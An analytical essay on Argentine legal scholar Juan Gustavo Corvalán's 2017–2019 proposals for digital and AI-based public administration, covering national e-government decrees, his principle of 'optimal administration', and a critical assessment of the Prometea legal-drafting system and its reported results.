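# Juan Gustavo Corvalán on digital and intelligent public administration (Administración 4.0)

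## Argentine administrative law and the digital state before 2017

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions about people and how people can contest those decisions. Juan Gustavo Corvalán, an Argentine professor in this field, argued in articles from 2017 to 2019 that digital technology and artificial intelligence require new principles of administrative law as well as new tools. He used the name Administración 4.0 for a public administration that is digital and based on artificial intelligence. The name alludes to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a term that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularized. When Corvalán began writing, some of the Argentine law he started from was 45 years old and some was only a few months old.

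Corvalán (2017) gave the first full statement of the argument in *Administración Pública digital e inteligente*. He was then a professor of administrative law at the University of Buenos Aires. He was also a judge of the city's administrative and tax courts and was serving as deputy prosecutor general for administrative and tax cases before the city's highest court. His team later built the Prometea system in the prosecution service. *Administración Pública Inteligente en Argentina* (Corvalán, 2017), a shorter companion piece, surveys the national rules on digital government.

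Argentina is a federation, and the City of Buenos Aires has its own government, courts and procedure law. Most of the rules in the two articles are national, although Corvalán held his judicial posts in the city. The city had been building a digital system since 2008, and Corvalán reports that the national rules were based on it.

### The administrative act

An administrative act is a unilateral decision by a public body that directly affects someone's rights, such as granting or refusing a permit. Because it takes effect without that person's agreement, the law attaches conditions to it. *Ley 19549* (1972), the administrative procedure statute usually cited as Law 19.549, sets those conditions for the national administration. The city's procedure law has the same requirements under the same article numbers.

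Suppose a woman applies to the national communications regulator for an amateur radio licence, which the rules grant to anybody who passes an examination. Articles 7 and 8 of the statute, as they stood in 2017, applied to her case as follows.

| Element | Requirement | In the radio licence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The body that decides has legal authority over the matter | The regulator decides, not a ministry |
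| Cause | The decision rests on real facts and on the applicable law | She passed, and the rules grant a licence to those who pass |
| Object | The content is definite and possible, and answers every request in the application | A licence of a stated class, in her name |
| Procedure | The body first takes the essential steps, including a legal opinion where the act may affect rights | Staff check her papers and the legal department gives its opinion |
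| Reasons | The text gives the concrete grounds for the decision | The licence cites the examination result and the rule |
| Purpose | The body pursues the end for which it holds the power, by proportionate means | Orderly use of the airwaves, not a favour to a friend |
| Form | An express, written decision with place, date and the signature of the issuing authority | The director signs it in Buenos Aires on a given day |

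A serious defect in one of these elements makes the act void, and a lesser one allows a court to annul it. Exceptions to the required form are allowed only where the circumstances permit. Under the text on Infoleg, the government's database of legislation, in May 2017, an applicant also had the right to offer evidence and to receive a decision that expressly addressed her main arguments.

The official's will is not listed in the table, though a later reform added it to article 7. Legal writers held that every act presupposes it, and an act was void if essential error, fraud or violence had displaced the will of the administration. In 1972 people had little reason to ask whose will it was, because the person who signed an act had also made the decision, or at least answered for it.

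The law leaves officials more to decide in some cases than in others. A power is regulated when the law fixes the decision once certain facts are shown. The radio licence is an example. If the applicant passed and meets the other conditions, the regulator must grant it, and the official only checks that these conditions are met. A power is discretionary when the official may choose among lawful outcomes, for instance when forty community radio stations apply for a subsidy and the budget covers ten. Even then, the official must have competence, rely on true facts, state reasons and pursue a lawful purpose. The law mainly leaves open the object of the decision. Many powers are mixed. With a fine, the law often defines the offence and the maximum, and the official chooses the amount.

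The state is a legal person and can act only through people, so the law also needs a rule for when an official's conduct counts as the conduct of the state. Administrative lawyers use the theory of the organ (*teoría del órgano*), which treats the office as part of the state and what its holder does in that capacity as an act of the state. The official is therefore not an outside representative, as a lawyer is for a client. When the director signs the licence, the regulator has granted it, and the licence remains valid even if the director resigns the next morning. Under Article 3 of Law 19.549, a body's competence comes from the Constitution, statutes and regulations, and the body must exercise that competence and may not transfer it to another unless a rule expressly allows this.

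### The decrees of 2016 and 2017

Congress had created a legal basis for digital procedure well before the government acted. The digital signature law of 2001 (Law 25.506) gave legal value to electronic documents and signatures, and required the national state to promote their mass use and move gradually away from paper. Law 27.078 of 2014, known as Argentina Digital, declared information and communication technologies a matter of public interest. It also guaranteed a human right to communications, which Corvalán read as recognizing access to the technologies themselves as a human right. The government of President Mauricio Macri then set up the systems for digital procedure by decree, within eleven months.

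The State Modernisation Plan came first. Argentina's national executive, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, approved it on 1 March 2016 in *Decreto 434/2016* (2016). The plan has five axes: technology and digital government, human resources, management by results, open government, and cooperation with the provinces, municipalities and the city of Buenos Aires. It gave citizens nothing they could use immediately, but it required national bodies and state companies to submit modernisation proposals to a new Ministry of Modernisation. Its tasks included introducing electronic files across the public sector, creating a platform for dealing with citizens remotely, and ending requests for information that the administration already held.

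Corvalán misnumbers this decree as 436/16 in a footnote that appears in both 2017 articles, although elsewhere in them he writes 434/2016. The number is 434 in the official text and in the recitals of a later measure in the Boletín Oficial, the official gazette.

Blutman and Hoya (2019), in *Reinventando la rueda-cuadrada*, found that the plan also carried over many guidelines from the modernisation plan of President De la Rúa (1999–2001) and from a project of the Kirchner governments. The Macri government justified replacing the 2001 plan on the grounds that it took no account of social networks, mobile applications or open government.

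On 6 April 2016 the government introduced the electronic document system GDE (Gestión Documental Electrónica) with *Decreto 561* (2016) and required national bodies to use it. Officials use GDE to open a file, give it a title and number, add and sign documents, send it to another office and follow its movements. In their 2018 survey, *El procedimiento administrativo digital*, Melisa Rabán and Sá Zeichen say that files move between offices instantly, several people can consult a file at once, pages do not go missing, and the log of who did what makes it harder to let a case stall unnoticed. They give no measurements of these benefits, and Rabán is not a detached observer, since Corvalán thanks her in his first article for help in compiling the rules. By January 2018 Rabán and Sá Zeichen had counted 94 decrees and resolutions on GDE from 2016 and 2017 alone.

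The decisive text for citizens was the Ministerio de Modernización's *Decreto 1063/2016* (2016), of 4 October, which approved the remote filing platform TAD (Trámites a Distancia). The radio applicant could now log in with the key she used for tax or social security, upload her application and follow its progress. If she had only paper documents, she could ask the public body to scan them. Her user account served as her legal address for the case, so notices delivered there were valid. The system recorded the date and time of everything she filed. The official who granted the licence signed it with a cryptographic device, while a simpler system certificate was enough for reports and other documents that are not administrative acts.

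TAD was convenient, but it also created a new risk for citizens. Under its detailed rules, the authorities consider a person notified on the first working day after the notice enters the account, and deadlines run from then. Users are responsible for checking their accounts often enough. The authorities also presume that anything done in an account was done by its user. Rabán and Sá Zeichen argued that users should be able to rebut this presumption by showing that somebody had stolen or misused their access.

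Two less prominent decrees of late 2016 filled gaps. One gave digitised documents the status of originals in place of the paper versions. The other required national bodies to exchange information with each other, so that citizens would not have to carry certificates from one office to another.

Decree 87/2017, of 2 February 2017, set up the Digital Platform of the National Public Sector. Corvalán lists its parts as web portals, mobile applications, a guide to procedures, telephone and text-message services, social network accounts, in-person service offices, and a digital profile for each citizen. Citizens could use the profile to look up procedures, book appointments and reach the services of different agencies from one place. He links this to the United Nations' idea of integrated government, in which citizens use a single portal without needing to know which authority provides the service.

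By the end of 2017 the electronic file was the norm inside the national administration. The government reissued the general procedure regulation that November, and article 1 of the *Reglamento de Procedimientos Administrativos* (1972), in Infoleg's text, now provides that administrative files are processed electronically. The duty applied only to the state, so citizens could still hand in paper at the counter, and the office then had to digitise it. Full digital processing, from application to decision, came only with Decree 733/2018.

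That option mattered in a region where many people were not online. Corvalán cites a 2016 industry study of Latin America and the Caribbean, which found that 363 million people, 57% of the population, had internet coverage but did not use it, while 207 million did. He was also cautious about results in Argentina, writing that the country was taking its first steps and that there were no statistics to show whether procedures had improved.

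### Paper, offices and office hours

Rabán and Sá Zeichen thought that these changes mostly required no new law beyond the decrees themselves. They argued that an electronic file has the same concept, structure and functions as a paper one and is simply faster and more accessible. Law 19.549 therefore needed no reform to accommodate it, apart from some mention of the equivalence of the two formats and a few principles. Practice up to that point supported this view. A digital document is a written document, Law 25.506 makes a digital signature valid, and national bodies were issuing administrative acts through GDE under Law 19.549, which dates from 1972.

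Corvalán wrote that administrative lawyers had generally treated technology as a way to update the format of files, documents, notices and signatures. This claim is sweeping, and he offers no survey of the literature to support it; Sá Zeichen, for one, had published on electronic procedure in 2014. But he could point to specific doctrines that still assumed the state worked from physical offices. Deconcentration, for example, is the transfer of powers to subordinate bodies, and in its territorial form it means moving staff and premises closer to the public. Corvalán argued that if people deal with the state through a portal, it generally makes little sense to speak of territorial deconcentration. He saw a similar change in the theory of the organ once public bodies answer people through social networks. The city had recently obliged its communes, the districts into which it is divided, to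 keep accounts on the main networks, and it is not obvious which official speaks for the state in a reply there, or with what competence.

The Argentine Constitution protects the right to petition the authorities. Corvalán reasoned that an administration that goes digital obstructs this right unless it offers people a digital channel on the same terms as its own. His example came from Costa Rica, where the road safety authority had withdrawn a web page for booking driving licence appointments. In 2014 the constitutional chamber of the country's supreme court ordered the authority to keep the page, because people have a fundamental right to deal with public bodies electronically, a right that had no settled place in Argentine doctrine.

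TAD accepted documents at any hour of any day, but under the November 2017 regulation a document uploaded on a Sunday still counted as filed on the next working day. There may be good reasons for this rule, since deadlines bind citizens as well as officials, but it illustrates the gap Corvalán saw in 2017 between a government that had digitised files, signatures and notices and a legal doctrine that still assumed paper, offices and office hours. He said that digital and physical services should complement each other. He objected to reform that only adapted the classic procedures to the technology, which he compared to replacing the typewriters in state offices with basic computers.

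## 2017: from good administration to optimal administration

In *Administración Pública digital e inteligente*, Corvalán argued that administrative law should replace good administration (*buena administración*) with optimal administration (*óptima administración*). Good administration is a right, developed mainly in European law, to fair, reasoned and timely treatment by public bodies. The best-known statement of this right is Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, from 2000. It requires the Union's institutions to handle people's affairs impartially and within a reasonable time, hear them before taking measures that harm them, let them see their files, and give reasons for decisions. People can also claim compensation for damage the institutions cause.

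### The argument of the 2017 article

His first premise is that digital technology changes the substance of administration as well as its tools. Computers now process information in ways that only brains could before, and distance and waiting have lost much of their importance. He compares this with the invention of writing. Human memory is partial and distorted, handles complex data such as numbers poorly, and is lost when a person dies. Writing overcame these limits, and written processes then shaped organisations and their procedures. If digital technology has a similar effect, many rules that made sense in a system of paper and printing will become obsolete.

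The second premise concerns good administration, which Corvalán divides into two parts. One is a set of access rights, such as the rights to petition the authorities, consult files, obtain public information and use public services. The other is a set of standards that require officials to act fairly, effectively, within a reasonable time and in coordination with each other. These standards also help determine whether the state is liable for harm that its action or inaction causes. Corvalán objects that lawyers developed the right to good administration while the internet was spreading, but generally did not connect the two. He therefore considers the components of good administration necessary but not sufficient, and prefers to speak of an optimal administration that includes a principle of maximisation.

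Corvalán takes the terms "optimise" and "maximise" from the philosopher Otfried Höffe. Optimising means weighing all the relevant criteria against each other to find the best overall situation, while maximising means seeking the greatest attainable degree of one particular thing. For maximisation, he also cites the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to ensure a child's survival and development to the maximum extent possible. He cites no treaty for optimisation, but notes that the State Modernisation Plan of 2016 includes it among its principles for organising the administration.

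The two principles can conflict. Suppose the communications regulator can issue radio licences in an average of two days if it takes applications only online, or five if it also takes them at a counter. Maximising speed favours the online-only option. Optimising means weighing speed against the interests of applicants who cannot use the portal, so the choice depends on the weight given to each. Corvalán calls both principles cardinal but does not explain how to set the weights or which principle prevails.

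### Eighteen digital principles

Corvalán lists, in a single series, eighteen principles that he argues administrative law should incorporate, and refers readers to the 2007 Ibero-American Charter on Electronic Government for more detail. The principles can be grouped by what they require.

| Requirement | Principles | In the radio licence |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach and use the service | Digital accessibility, affordability, digital inclusion, digital literacy, usability, personalisation, web neutrality | The applicant can complete the form on a cheap phone, with help if she needs it |
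| Records remain safe and verifiable | Digital security, conservation, durability, traceability | She can prove years later what she filed and when |
| Systems work together and keep working | Interoperability, internal consistency, integrity of the service, robustness, scalability | The regulator obtains her tax certificate directly from the tax agency |
| The technology suits its setting and can last | Technological adequacy, technological sustainability | A small office does not buy a system that it cannot maintain |

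Several of these look more like engineering specifications than legal principles. Scalability, for instance, is a system's capacity to keep performing well as the number of users grows. But it could matter legally if too many users crashed the filing platform on the last day for subsidy applications. An applicant who missed the deadline could then argue that the state had failed in one of its own duties. Corvalán does not work out such cases or say whether the remedy would be a longer deadline, annulment or compensation.

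Many of the requirements already existed as rules. On the integrity, durability and safekeeping of data, Corvalán's footnotes cite many laws, decrees and resolutions, most of them from the City of Buenos Aires. He proposed raising such requirements from technical regulation to general principles that could guide the interpretation of all administrative law.

### Offices, time and the single digital window

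Corvalán also wanted to revise older categories such as hierarchy, decentralisation and territorial deconcentration, which come from a period when dealing with the state meant going to a place during certain hours. He argued that citizens' relationship with the state no longer necessarily involves an office or a front desk with opening hours. Its new centre is the single digital window, a portal that delivers services to the citizen's computer or phone.

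His claim that sequential time was beginning to dissolve into a world of immediate events is harder to accept as it stands. Electronic files remove many of the waits between desks, but some steps must follow a set order to protect people. A digital system can shorten these steps but cannot reverse them. For example, an authority must hear the applicant before it refuses her, and obtain a legal opinion before it issues an act that may affect her rights.

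### The right to deal with the administration digitally

If the portal replaces the front desk, access to the portal becomes a legal question. In the companion article published in Chile, Corvalán argued that citizens have a right to deal with the administration digitally, based mainly on the constitutional right to petition. He also relied on the right to equality, understood as equal access, and on the principle in Law 19.549 that relaxes formalities in the citizen's favour. He thought digital access might count as an implicit human right, since people need it to exercise other rights. Spain's 2015 administrative procedure law offered an explicit model, although Spanish writers disagreed about whether dealing with the state electronically was a right, a duty or an option.

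Both articles also rely on texts of the United Nations (UN) and the Organization of American States (OAS). The UN texts call for technology that is accessible, affordable and adapted to local languages and cultures. The OAS Charter encourages the use of technology for human development, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has linked wider internet access to closing the digital divide. Corvalán notes that UN and OAS recommendations are soft law, so a state that ignores them incurs no international responsibility, and he finds it hard to accept something non-binding as law. The recommendations can support a generous reading of the right to petition, but they do not create the new right by themselves.

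Corvalán's one judicial example is the 2014 Costa Rican ruling on the web page for driving licence appointments. The passage he quotes rests largely on the fact that the authority had offered the service and then withdrawn it, which the court called a regressive decision. This reasoning supports a narrower right than the one he wanted, because it protects people who already have a digital channel but does not oblige an authority that has never had one to create it.

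Other Costa Rican decisions better show how far such a right can go. Miranda Bonilla's *El acceso a Internet como derecho fundamental* (2016) describes how the same constitutional chamber recognised internet access as a fundamental right in 2010, drawing on a French decision from the previous year. In 2012 the chamber heard the case of a neighbourhood in Golfito that had no broadband. The judges gave the state electricity and telecommunications company two months to propose a project to the national telecommunications fund, which would then assess whether it was viable. They did not order a particular network or speed.

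The right also has limits. In February 2015 the Sala Constitucional accepted a public body's decision to block a woman's email (*Res. Nº 2015001988*, 2015). The judges found the block proportionate because it kept her messages from obstructing the staff's work and she could ask the body to lift it, which she had not done in more than two years. According to APC (2024), an international network that works on internet rights, a 2023 constitutional reform in Costa Rica made access to telecommunications and information technologies a fundamental right.

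### Artificial intelligence as a second transformation

Corvalán called artificial intelligence a transformation of a transformation. The first was the move to open and digital government, which was still under way when he wrote. It changed how public bodies store, send and publish information, but officials still had to find what mattered in a file and decide what to do with it. Artificial intelligence can take over part of that work, and he expected it to settle matters that had required many steps and procedures.

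He explains the technology by defining intelligence as the capacity to process information to solve problems. A machine can have this capacity without copying the brain, just as engineers built aircraft without copying the way birds fly. He observes that people often stop calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it. His example is Apple's voice assistant Siri, which people tend to dismiss because it often fails, even though at other times it gives a useful answer in less than a second. He considers the technology valuable because it finds relevant patterns in data. Google's translation service produced reasonable translations this way, without needing the grammar of each language.

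He imagined voice assistants and chatbots that would answer citizens' questions directly, so that nobody had to search through endless web pages. Blind people could use a voice assistant to complete procedures. A system with access to digitised medical records could help patients and health authorities follow treatment. These were forecasts, and he gave no example of a public body that already offered such services. Chatbots, at least, have since arrived, and Lara Ortiz (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial para la simplificación administrativa y la integridad pública*, lists them among the tools that Spanish regional laws promote for informing the public.

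Corvalán predicted that access to artificial intelligence would be one of the most important rights of the coming years. He also raised two problems that he took up in his later work: systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and how much human intervention a decision needs to be legitimate.

### Does "optimal" add anything to "good"?

The proposal matters legally only if optimal administration requires something that good administration does not. It arguably requires more than Article 41 of the EU Charter. An office that works on paper, hears applicants, gives reasons and decides within sixty days complies with Article 41 if sixty days is a reasonable time. Under optimal administration, an applicant could ask why the office still takes sixty days when an available system would allow it to decide in five. Corvalán wanted continuous improvement and permanent updating, which amounts to a duty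 to innovate.

The difference between good and optimal administration almost disappears if good administration is understood as Uruguayan lawyers understand it. The term has been in Uruguay's Constitution since 1952. In *Buena administración en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, Schiavi (2026), a Uruguayan professor of administrative law, follows an older doctrine under which good administration means pursuing public ends in the most suitable and most convenient way, rather than a midpoint between bad and optimal administration. Later writers in this tradition added the lowest possible cost, good use of time and the avoidance of useless steps. On this view, the office that takes sixty days may already be failing in its duty, and "optimal" adds nothing to "good".

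Schiavi also weakens the premise that good administration developed without regard to technology. He discusses a work by Sánchez Acevedo, which he dates to 2016, a year before Corvalán's article. It set out a right to good electronic administration that included electronic transparency, due process and participation. For artificial intelligence, Schiavi relies on the 2023 Ibero-American charter on its use in public administration. Under the charter, people should know when they are dealing with an artificial intelligence system and be able to understand its results and challenge its effects. The charter also provides for algorithmic audits. Schiavi treats all of this as part of good administration, without which he considers the introduction of artificial intelligence inconceivable. Lara Ortiz likewise uses good administration as the standard for artificial intelligence in Spanish law.

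Argentine legislators also chose the term "good administration". In June 2024 the Congreso de la Nación Argentina passed *Ley Nº 27.742* (2024), a broad reform known as the Ley de Bases. Ciminelli (2025) reports that it added Article 1 bis to Law 19.549, listing fundamental principles of administrative procedure, including transparency, administrative simplification and good administration. The list does not include optimal administration, Corvalán's proposed replacement. *Los nuevos principios del procedimiento administrativo*, a commentary on the reform, traces most of the listed principles to earlier supranational law, case law and doctrine. The reform therefore confirmed established ideas.

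It is unclear whether a court could apply the stronger standard. Judges can determine whether an authority heard the applicant or gave reasons, because these are yes-or-no questions. To find that an administration was not optimal, they would have to compare what it did with the alternatives and decide how much weight to give speed, cost, security and access. Elected authorities normally make these choices when they set budgets. The treaty phrases Corvalán cites are easier to apply because each concerns a particular good, such as health, but they do not establish a general duty to find the best balance among all goods.

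Courts have nevertheless imposed demanding digital duties on more familiar legal grounds. In the Golfito case, the Costa Rican judges ordered a project and an assessment but left the choice of solution to the authorities. On 11 September 2025, the Spanish Supreme Court ruled on access to the source code of a program that supports decisions on social benefits. Lara Ortiz reports that the court treated such access as one way to guarantee that automated decisions are transparent, to be weighed against possible risks to other rights. The court based its ruling on the right to public information, one of the access rights that Corvalán includes in good administration.

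His specific principles are therefore more useful to a judge than the standard above them. Traceability or interoperability can become a specific duty that a legislature can write into a statute and a court can check. Even then, recognising a principle does not guarantee that it will have an effect. Rejtman Farah (2025) argues that parts of the 2024 reform do not help make people's rights effective, even though the law expressly recognises a right to effective protection by the administration.

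### The digital divide and the cost of offices

The most obvious practical objection is that digital administration serves people who are already connected. Corvalán cites 2016 industry figures for Latin America and the Caribbean, which show that most people who were offline already had network coverage. They lacked other things, such as an affordable device, training or a reason to connect. The figures are a decade old and don't measure the gap in 2026, but they explain why he gave digital literacy so much importance.

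Corvalán acknowledged this objection in the companion article, where he warned that technology can deepen existing inequality and that people without basic digital skills have less chance of finding decent work. He concluded that the state has to act, because doing nothing would exclude the most vulnerable. He also admitted that the priority Argentine law gives to vulnerable groups had not yet produced tangible results.

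In the first article, Corvalán answers that the state should offer several channels, keep face-to-face contact, and practise inclusive innovation, which means starting from people's needs and rights and adapting technology to their circumstances. He adds that waiting also harms citizens. He argues that when public bodies stop moving paper files, someone in Neuquén in the south gains as much time as someone in Salta in the north. This argument is persuasive for work inside the administration, because even an applicant who files on paper benefits if her file then moves electronically. It is less persuasive for portals and assistants, which save time only for those who can use them.

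The reply is also hard to reconcile with his claim about cost. Corvalán wrote that the state spends far more on buildings, service counters, cleaning and paper than certain artificial intelligence systems would require, but he gave no figures for either. The comparison also assumes that spending on offices falls when the new system arrives, which depends on whether the offices stay open.

Suppose an office costs 100 a year to run, 70 for the premises and counter and 30 for paper and handling. If 80% of applicants move online, paper and handling might fall to 6. Adding a digital system that costs 40 a year brings the total to 116, because the office still runs the full counter for everyone else. If a smaller counter costing 35 is enough, the total falls to 81. The savings come mainly from cutting back the counter service that people without internet access depend on.

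Some of the saving may also come from shifting work to citizens. Lara Ortiz notes that simplification is sometimes internal and does not benefit citizens. An applicant who scans her own documents and checks her account for notices is doing work that staff used to do, and the public accounts do not record her time.

Corvalán is more convincing in his smallest example, a mayor who talks to residents live on Facebook for much less than printing, photocopies and travel would cost. A live broadcast needs little more than a phone, and a failed connection doesn't affect anyone's licence. A system that handles applications also needs maintenance, security and staff who can correct its mistakes, but his comparison with the cost of offices leaves out these expenses.

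## 2017 and 2018: Prometea and the legal conditions for using artificial intelligence

In 2017, while Corvalán was arguing for optimal administration, his team in the Buenos Aires city prosecution service built Prometea, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that drafts legal opinions. In *Inteligencia artificial*, Corvalán (2018) called it the first legal AI system in Latin America to work through a voice assistant and prepare an entire opinion. The article also lists legal conditions for using AI, which readers can use to assess Prometea. He submitted the article in September 2017, when Prometea was still experimental.

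### Drafting an opinion

Corvalán's office writes opinions advising the city's highest court on how to decide appeals in administrative and tax disputes, for example when a family has sued the city for a housing subsidy. In 2016 the office issued 912 opinions, not counting criminal matters.

Once a case is ready for a draft, a lawyer opens the file and starts Prometea by speaking into a phone or typing in a chat. The system asks for the case number and copies the case heading from the court's website. The lawyer names the topic, such as housing, and receives a template with the heading filled in. Prometea warns her if the template does not apply because a deadline has passed or a formal requirement is missing. It then asks more questions, adds laws and decrees, and tells her when the opinion is complete. She can print the draft, download it or send it to a colleague for correction. Staff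 check every draft before it goes for signature.

In this version the lawyer chooses the topic, and with it much of the legal approach. A predictive module, still in development, would also propose the outcome. *Prometea* (Corvalán, 2020) explains how it works. Given a case number, the program finds the lower courts' judgments among more than 300,000 documents on digital portals. It compares them with a database built from over 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier opinions, sorted by topic. If it finds a match, it proposes the solution adopted in the earlier case. It matches cases by keywords, which are strings of characters that recur in one type of case. The program suggests the keywords, and legal experts accept, improve or discard them.

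Corvalán hoped to draft more than half of the office's files with Prometea by the end of 2017. Corvalán and Palumbo, in *Inteligencia artificial*, describe how the office sorted its 169 tasks by how fully a machine could do them. According to *Prometea*, a case study published on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, the system could handle 54 tasks alone, 41 in part and 74 not at all. Corvalán's 2019 book on Prometea uses the same three categories. According to *IA y trabajo*, tasks in the last group need critical thinking or involve great uncertainty.

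### Intelligence in the interface

Corvalán thought Prometea's most important lesson was that its design could serve other parts of the state. He took the idea of "intelligence in the interface" from a 2008 talk by Tom Gruber, one of the creators of Siri. On a page of links, users choose their own route. A portal offers them channels, and a search engine finds content that matches their words. With an intelligent interface, users say what they need, and the program draws on several systems to solve the problem. It also uses what it knows about the user and improves with experience.

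A public body could offer its procedures this way. The radio applicant from the earlier examples could ask to renew her licence, answer two or three questions and receive a completed form. Corvalán expected this to help most the vulnerable people and people with disabilities, who have the most trouble with forms and menus.

The comparison between the two settings has a weakness. A lawyer in the prosecution service can recognise a wrong template because she knows the law and has the file in front of her, but many citizens could not. An assistant for the public therefore needs better safeguards than one for experts. An interface with detailed information about its users also needs their personal data, and in a footnote on health records, Corvalán says that robust data protection must come first.

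### COMPAS and the need for reasons

His main cautionary example was COMPAS, a commercial program used in United States criminal courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Only 20% of those predicted to commit violent crimes did so within two years. When ProPublica controlled for criminal history, reoffending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 77% more likely to receive a higher risk score for violent crime. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the analysis contained technical errors.

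Corvalán also cites Eric Loomis, who argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that COMPAS used gender improperly. He does not mention that Loomis lost in 2016. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to treat them as decisive.

Corvalán objected above all to the lack of reasons. He imagined a judge who rules that a man does not owe a disputed 20,000 pesos and says that he weighed various factors, without explaining how. In Argentina that would be an arbitrary judgment. A risk score that influences a parole decision has the same defect if nobody can say how the program weighed its factors. He concluded that Argentina's constitution and human rights treaties ruled out such systems in parole cases.

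A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose path from one to the other cannot be understood. COMPAS is an imperfect example because the main obstacle for defendants was that the company kept the calculation secret. Disclosure would remove that obstacle, but it would not make a large neural network understandable. Corvalán recognised both secrecy and unintelligibility as obstacles. He accepted trade secrecy for advertising or online sales, but not where human dignity is at stake.

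### The principles and the four bars

Corvalán proposed to add the following principles to the law.

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prevention and precaution | The state acts before harm occurs, against verified risks (prevention) and potential ones (precaution) |
| Algorithmic self-determination | People keep the right to know and choose, and systems use personal data only where necessary, relevant and proportionate to a stated purpose |
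| Algorithmic transparency | People can obtain an understandable explanation of the criteria behind a result |
| Impartial validator | Those who design, train or develop a system take no part in validating it, and public authorities do take part |
| Traceability | The system's operations can be explained step by step, from start to finish |
| Maximum access | Public bodies, and private ones that use public funds for the purpose, give the fullest access to how their systems process information |
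| Non-discrimination | Systems do not process data with bias based on race, sex, language, religion, opinion, origin, economic position or other social condition |

Under precaution he also set four bars. A system that affects fundamental rights, such as health, liberty, equality or security, may not be used in these circumstances:

1. Its source code is closed, or it is a black box.
2. It lacks algorithmic traceability.
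3. Nobody can guarantee an "off button" or a safe way to contain it.
4. At any stage of design, development or use, it proves to rest on distinctions that violate equality and non-discrimination.

The text does not say whether one circumstance is enough to rule out a system, but requiring more than one would make little sense, since a discriminatory system is unacceptable even if it can be switched off. The first circumstance is also very broad, because it rules out even a simple and fully intelligible program if the owner keeps the code closed.

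The fourth prohibition, on "distinctions", may be too narrow. Corvalán wrote that some American systems take race into account in their code, but COMPAS did not ask for a defendant's race. ProPublica found the racial disparity in COMPAS's results. The prohibition covers such a system only if it also applies to neutral factors with unequal effects.

### The reported results

The developers and the prosecution service supplied most of the published figures. The Inter-American Development Bank also published a study of Prometea, which the UNESCO Chair's *PROMETEA* summarises. *La transformación digital del Poder Judicial argentino*, Vazquez's 2025 survey for the technology company Colossus Lab, also mentions a civil court in the province of Chaco.

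| Task | Before | With Prometea | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opinions on housing rights | 174 days | 45 days | Corvalán |
| 6,000 corrections at the city's civil registry | 8 months | 2 months | Corvalán |
| A procurement document | 90 minutes | 1 minute | UNESCO Chair |
| Requests to send a case to trial | 167 days | 38 days | UNESCO Chair |
| Housing cases with a summons to third parties | 190 days | 42 days | UNESCO Chair |
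| A document in a debt enforcement case, Chaco | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Vazquez |

The baseline in each row is the earlier manual process. A template plausibly saves a great deal of typing, but the size of each saving is uncertain. For procurement, Corvalán gives the old time as two hours instead of 90 minutes. Apolitical reports that the time needed to settle a case fell from 167 to 38 days, while Vazquez applies the same figures to the time needed to prepare a request for trial. The figure for 1,000 housing opinions looks like an extrapolation, because the office issued only 912 opinions on all non-criminal subjects in 2016.

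A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Prometea's effect from that of other changes, such as electronic files or new staff. *IA y productividad judicial*, a later Inter-American Development Bank study, uses a better design. It examines a tool in the courts of Fortaleza, Brazil, that groups similar rulings, and compares the daily output of staff who use it with output under the traditional workflow.

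The accuracy figure usually given for Prometea is 96%. According to Apolitical, it comes from the office's own proof-of-concept tests and measures how often Prometea's proposed outcome matched a human expert's. Vazquez reports 98% on 161 routine files, a figure that also comes from the developers.

Corvalán describes another use, traffic accident claims, in more detail. The program had to classify the causal link between the event and the damage as intact or broken, because victims can lose compensation if it is broken. In a test on 18 randomly chosen rulings, he counted 17 answers as correct. Two of the 17 were cases that did not involve traffic accidents, which the program rightly passed to a human. In the other 15, the link was intact. A program that always answered "intact" would therefore have got at least 15 of the 16 traffic cases right.

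In a larger test, the program answered 83 of 86 cases correctly, or 96.5%, well above the roughly 71% that the constant answer would score in the province of Buenos Aires, where most of the training material came from. It is unclear from the article whether the 86 rulings were separate from those used to refine the keywords. When the team tried the program on 258 rulings from the city, whose courts it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 73.3%. Corvalán called this very positive, but by his own count the link was intact in 90.7% of the city's cases, so the constant answer would have been correct about 234 times, compared with the program's 189.

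The program read first-instance judgments, in which a judge had already ruled on the causal link. In making its "predictions", it was therefore largely recognising an outcome in a text, which is easier than forecasting one from the evidence.

### Objections to Prometea

One objection to calling Prometea artificial intelligence is that filling in templates is ordinary document automation. The 2018 description supports this objection, since the lawyer supplies the topic and the answers while the program retrieves data and assembles text. Corvalán could reply that he defines artificial intelligence broadly, as processes and technologies that let computers complement or replace people in specific tasks. He also says that the later versions combine an expert system, which follows rules, with machine learning. For a lawyer, the label matters less than the consequences. Prometea's simplicity helps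 it meet the demand for traceability, because staff can inspect a template or a list of keywords. The user can also see the main patterns behind an answer, for instance that the link was broken because the victim was at fault.

Corvalán's principle of the impartial validator excludes developers from validation, yet he and his team reported Prometea's accuracy figures. The principle covers systems that affect life, security, liberty or health, so he could argue that it doesn't apply to a draft on public employment. That argument is weaker when the case concerns a family without a home. The Development Bank's involvement gives the time savings some outside support, but the summary of its study reports no accuracy test. The code's status is also unclear. Corvalán says that every algorithm in Prometea is traceable, but he describes software and data hosted on a server outside the organisation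 that uses them. Best Practice AI's *The Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires* names a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, as the supplier. Outsiders would need access to the code to confirm his claim.

Reviewers may also come to approve drafts without much thought. Best Practice AI reports that the office approved all of the first 33 drafts, while the system was in use on 84 other cases. A system that is right 96% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of producing 33 correct drafts in a row, so 33 approvals are too few to tell good drafts from careless review. Corvalán replies that staff control the output. Apolitical confirms that review is compulsory, but also reports that staff do not have to record when they used Prometea. Without such records, the office cannot easily find out how often reviewers corrected a draft or how long they spent on it.

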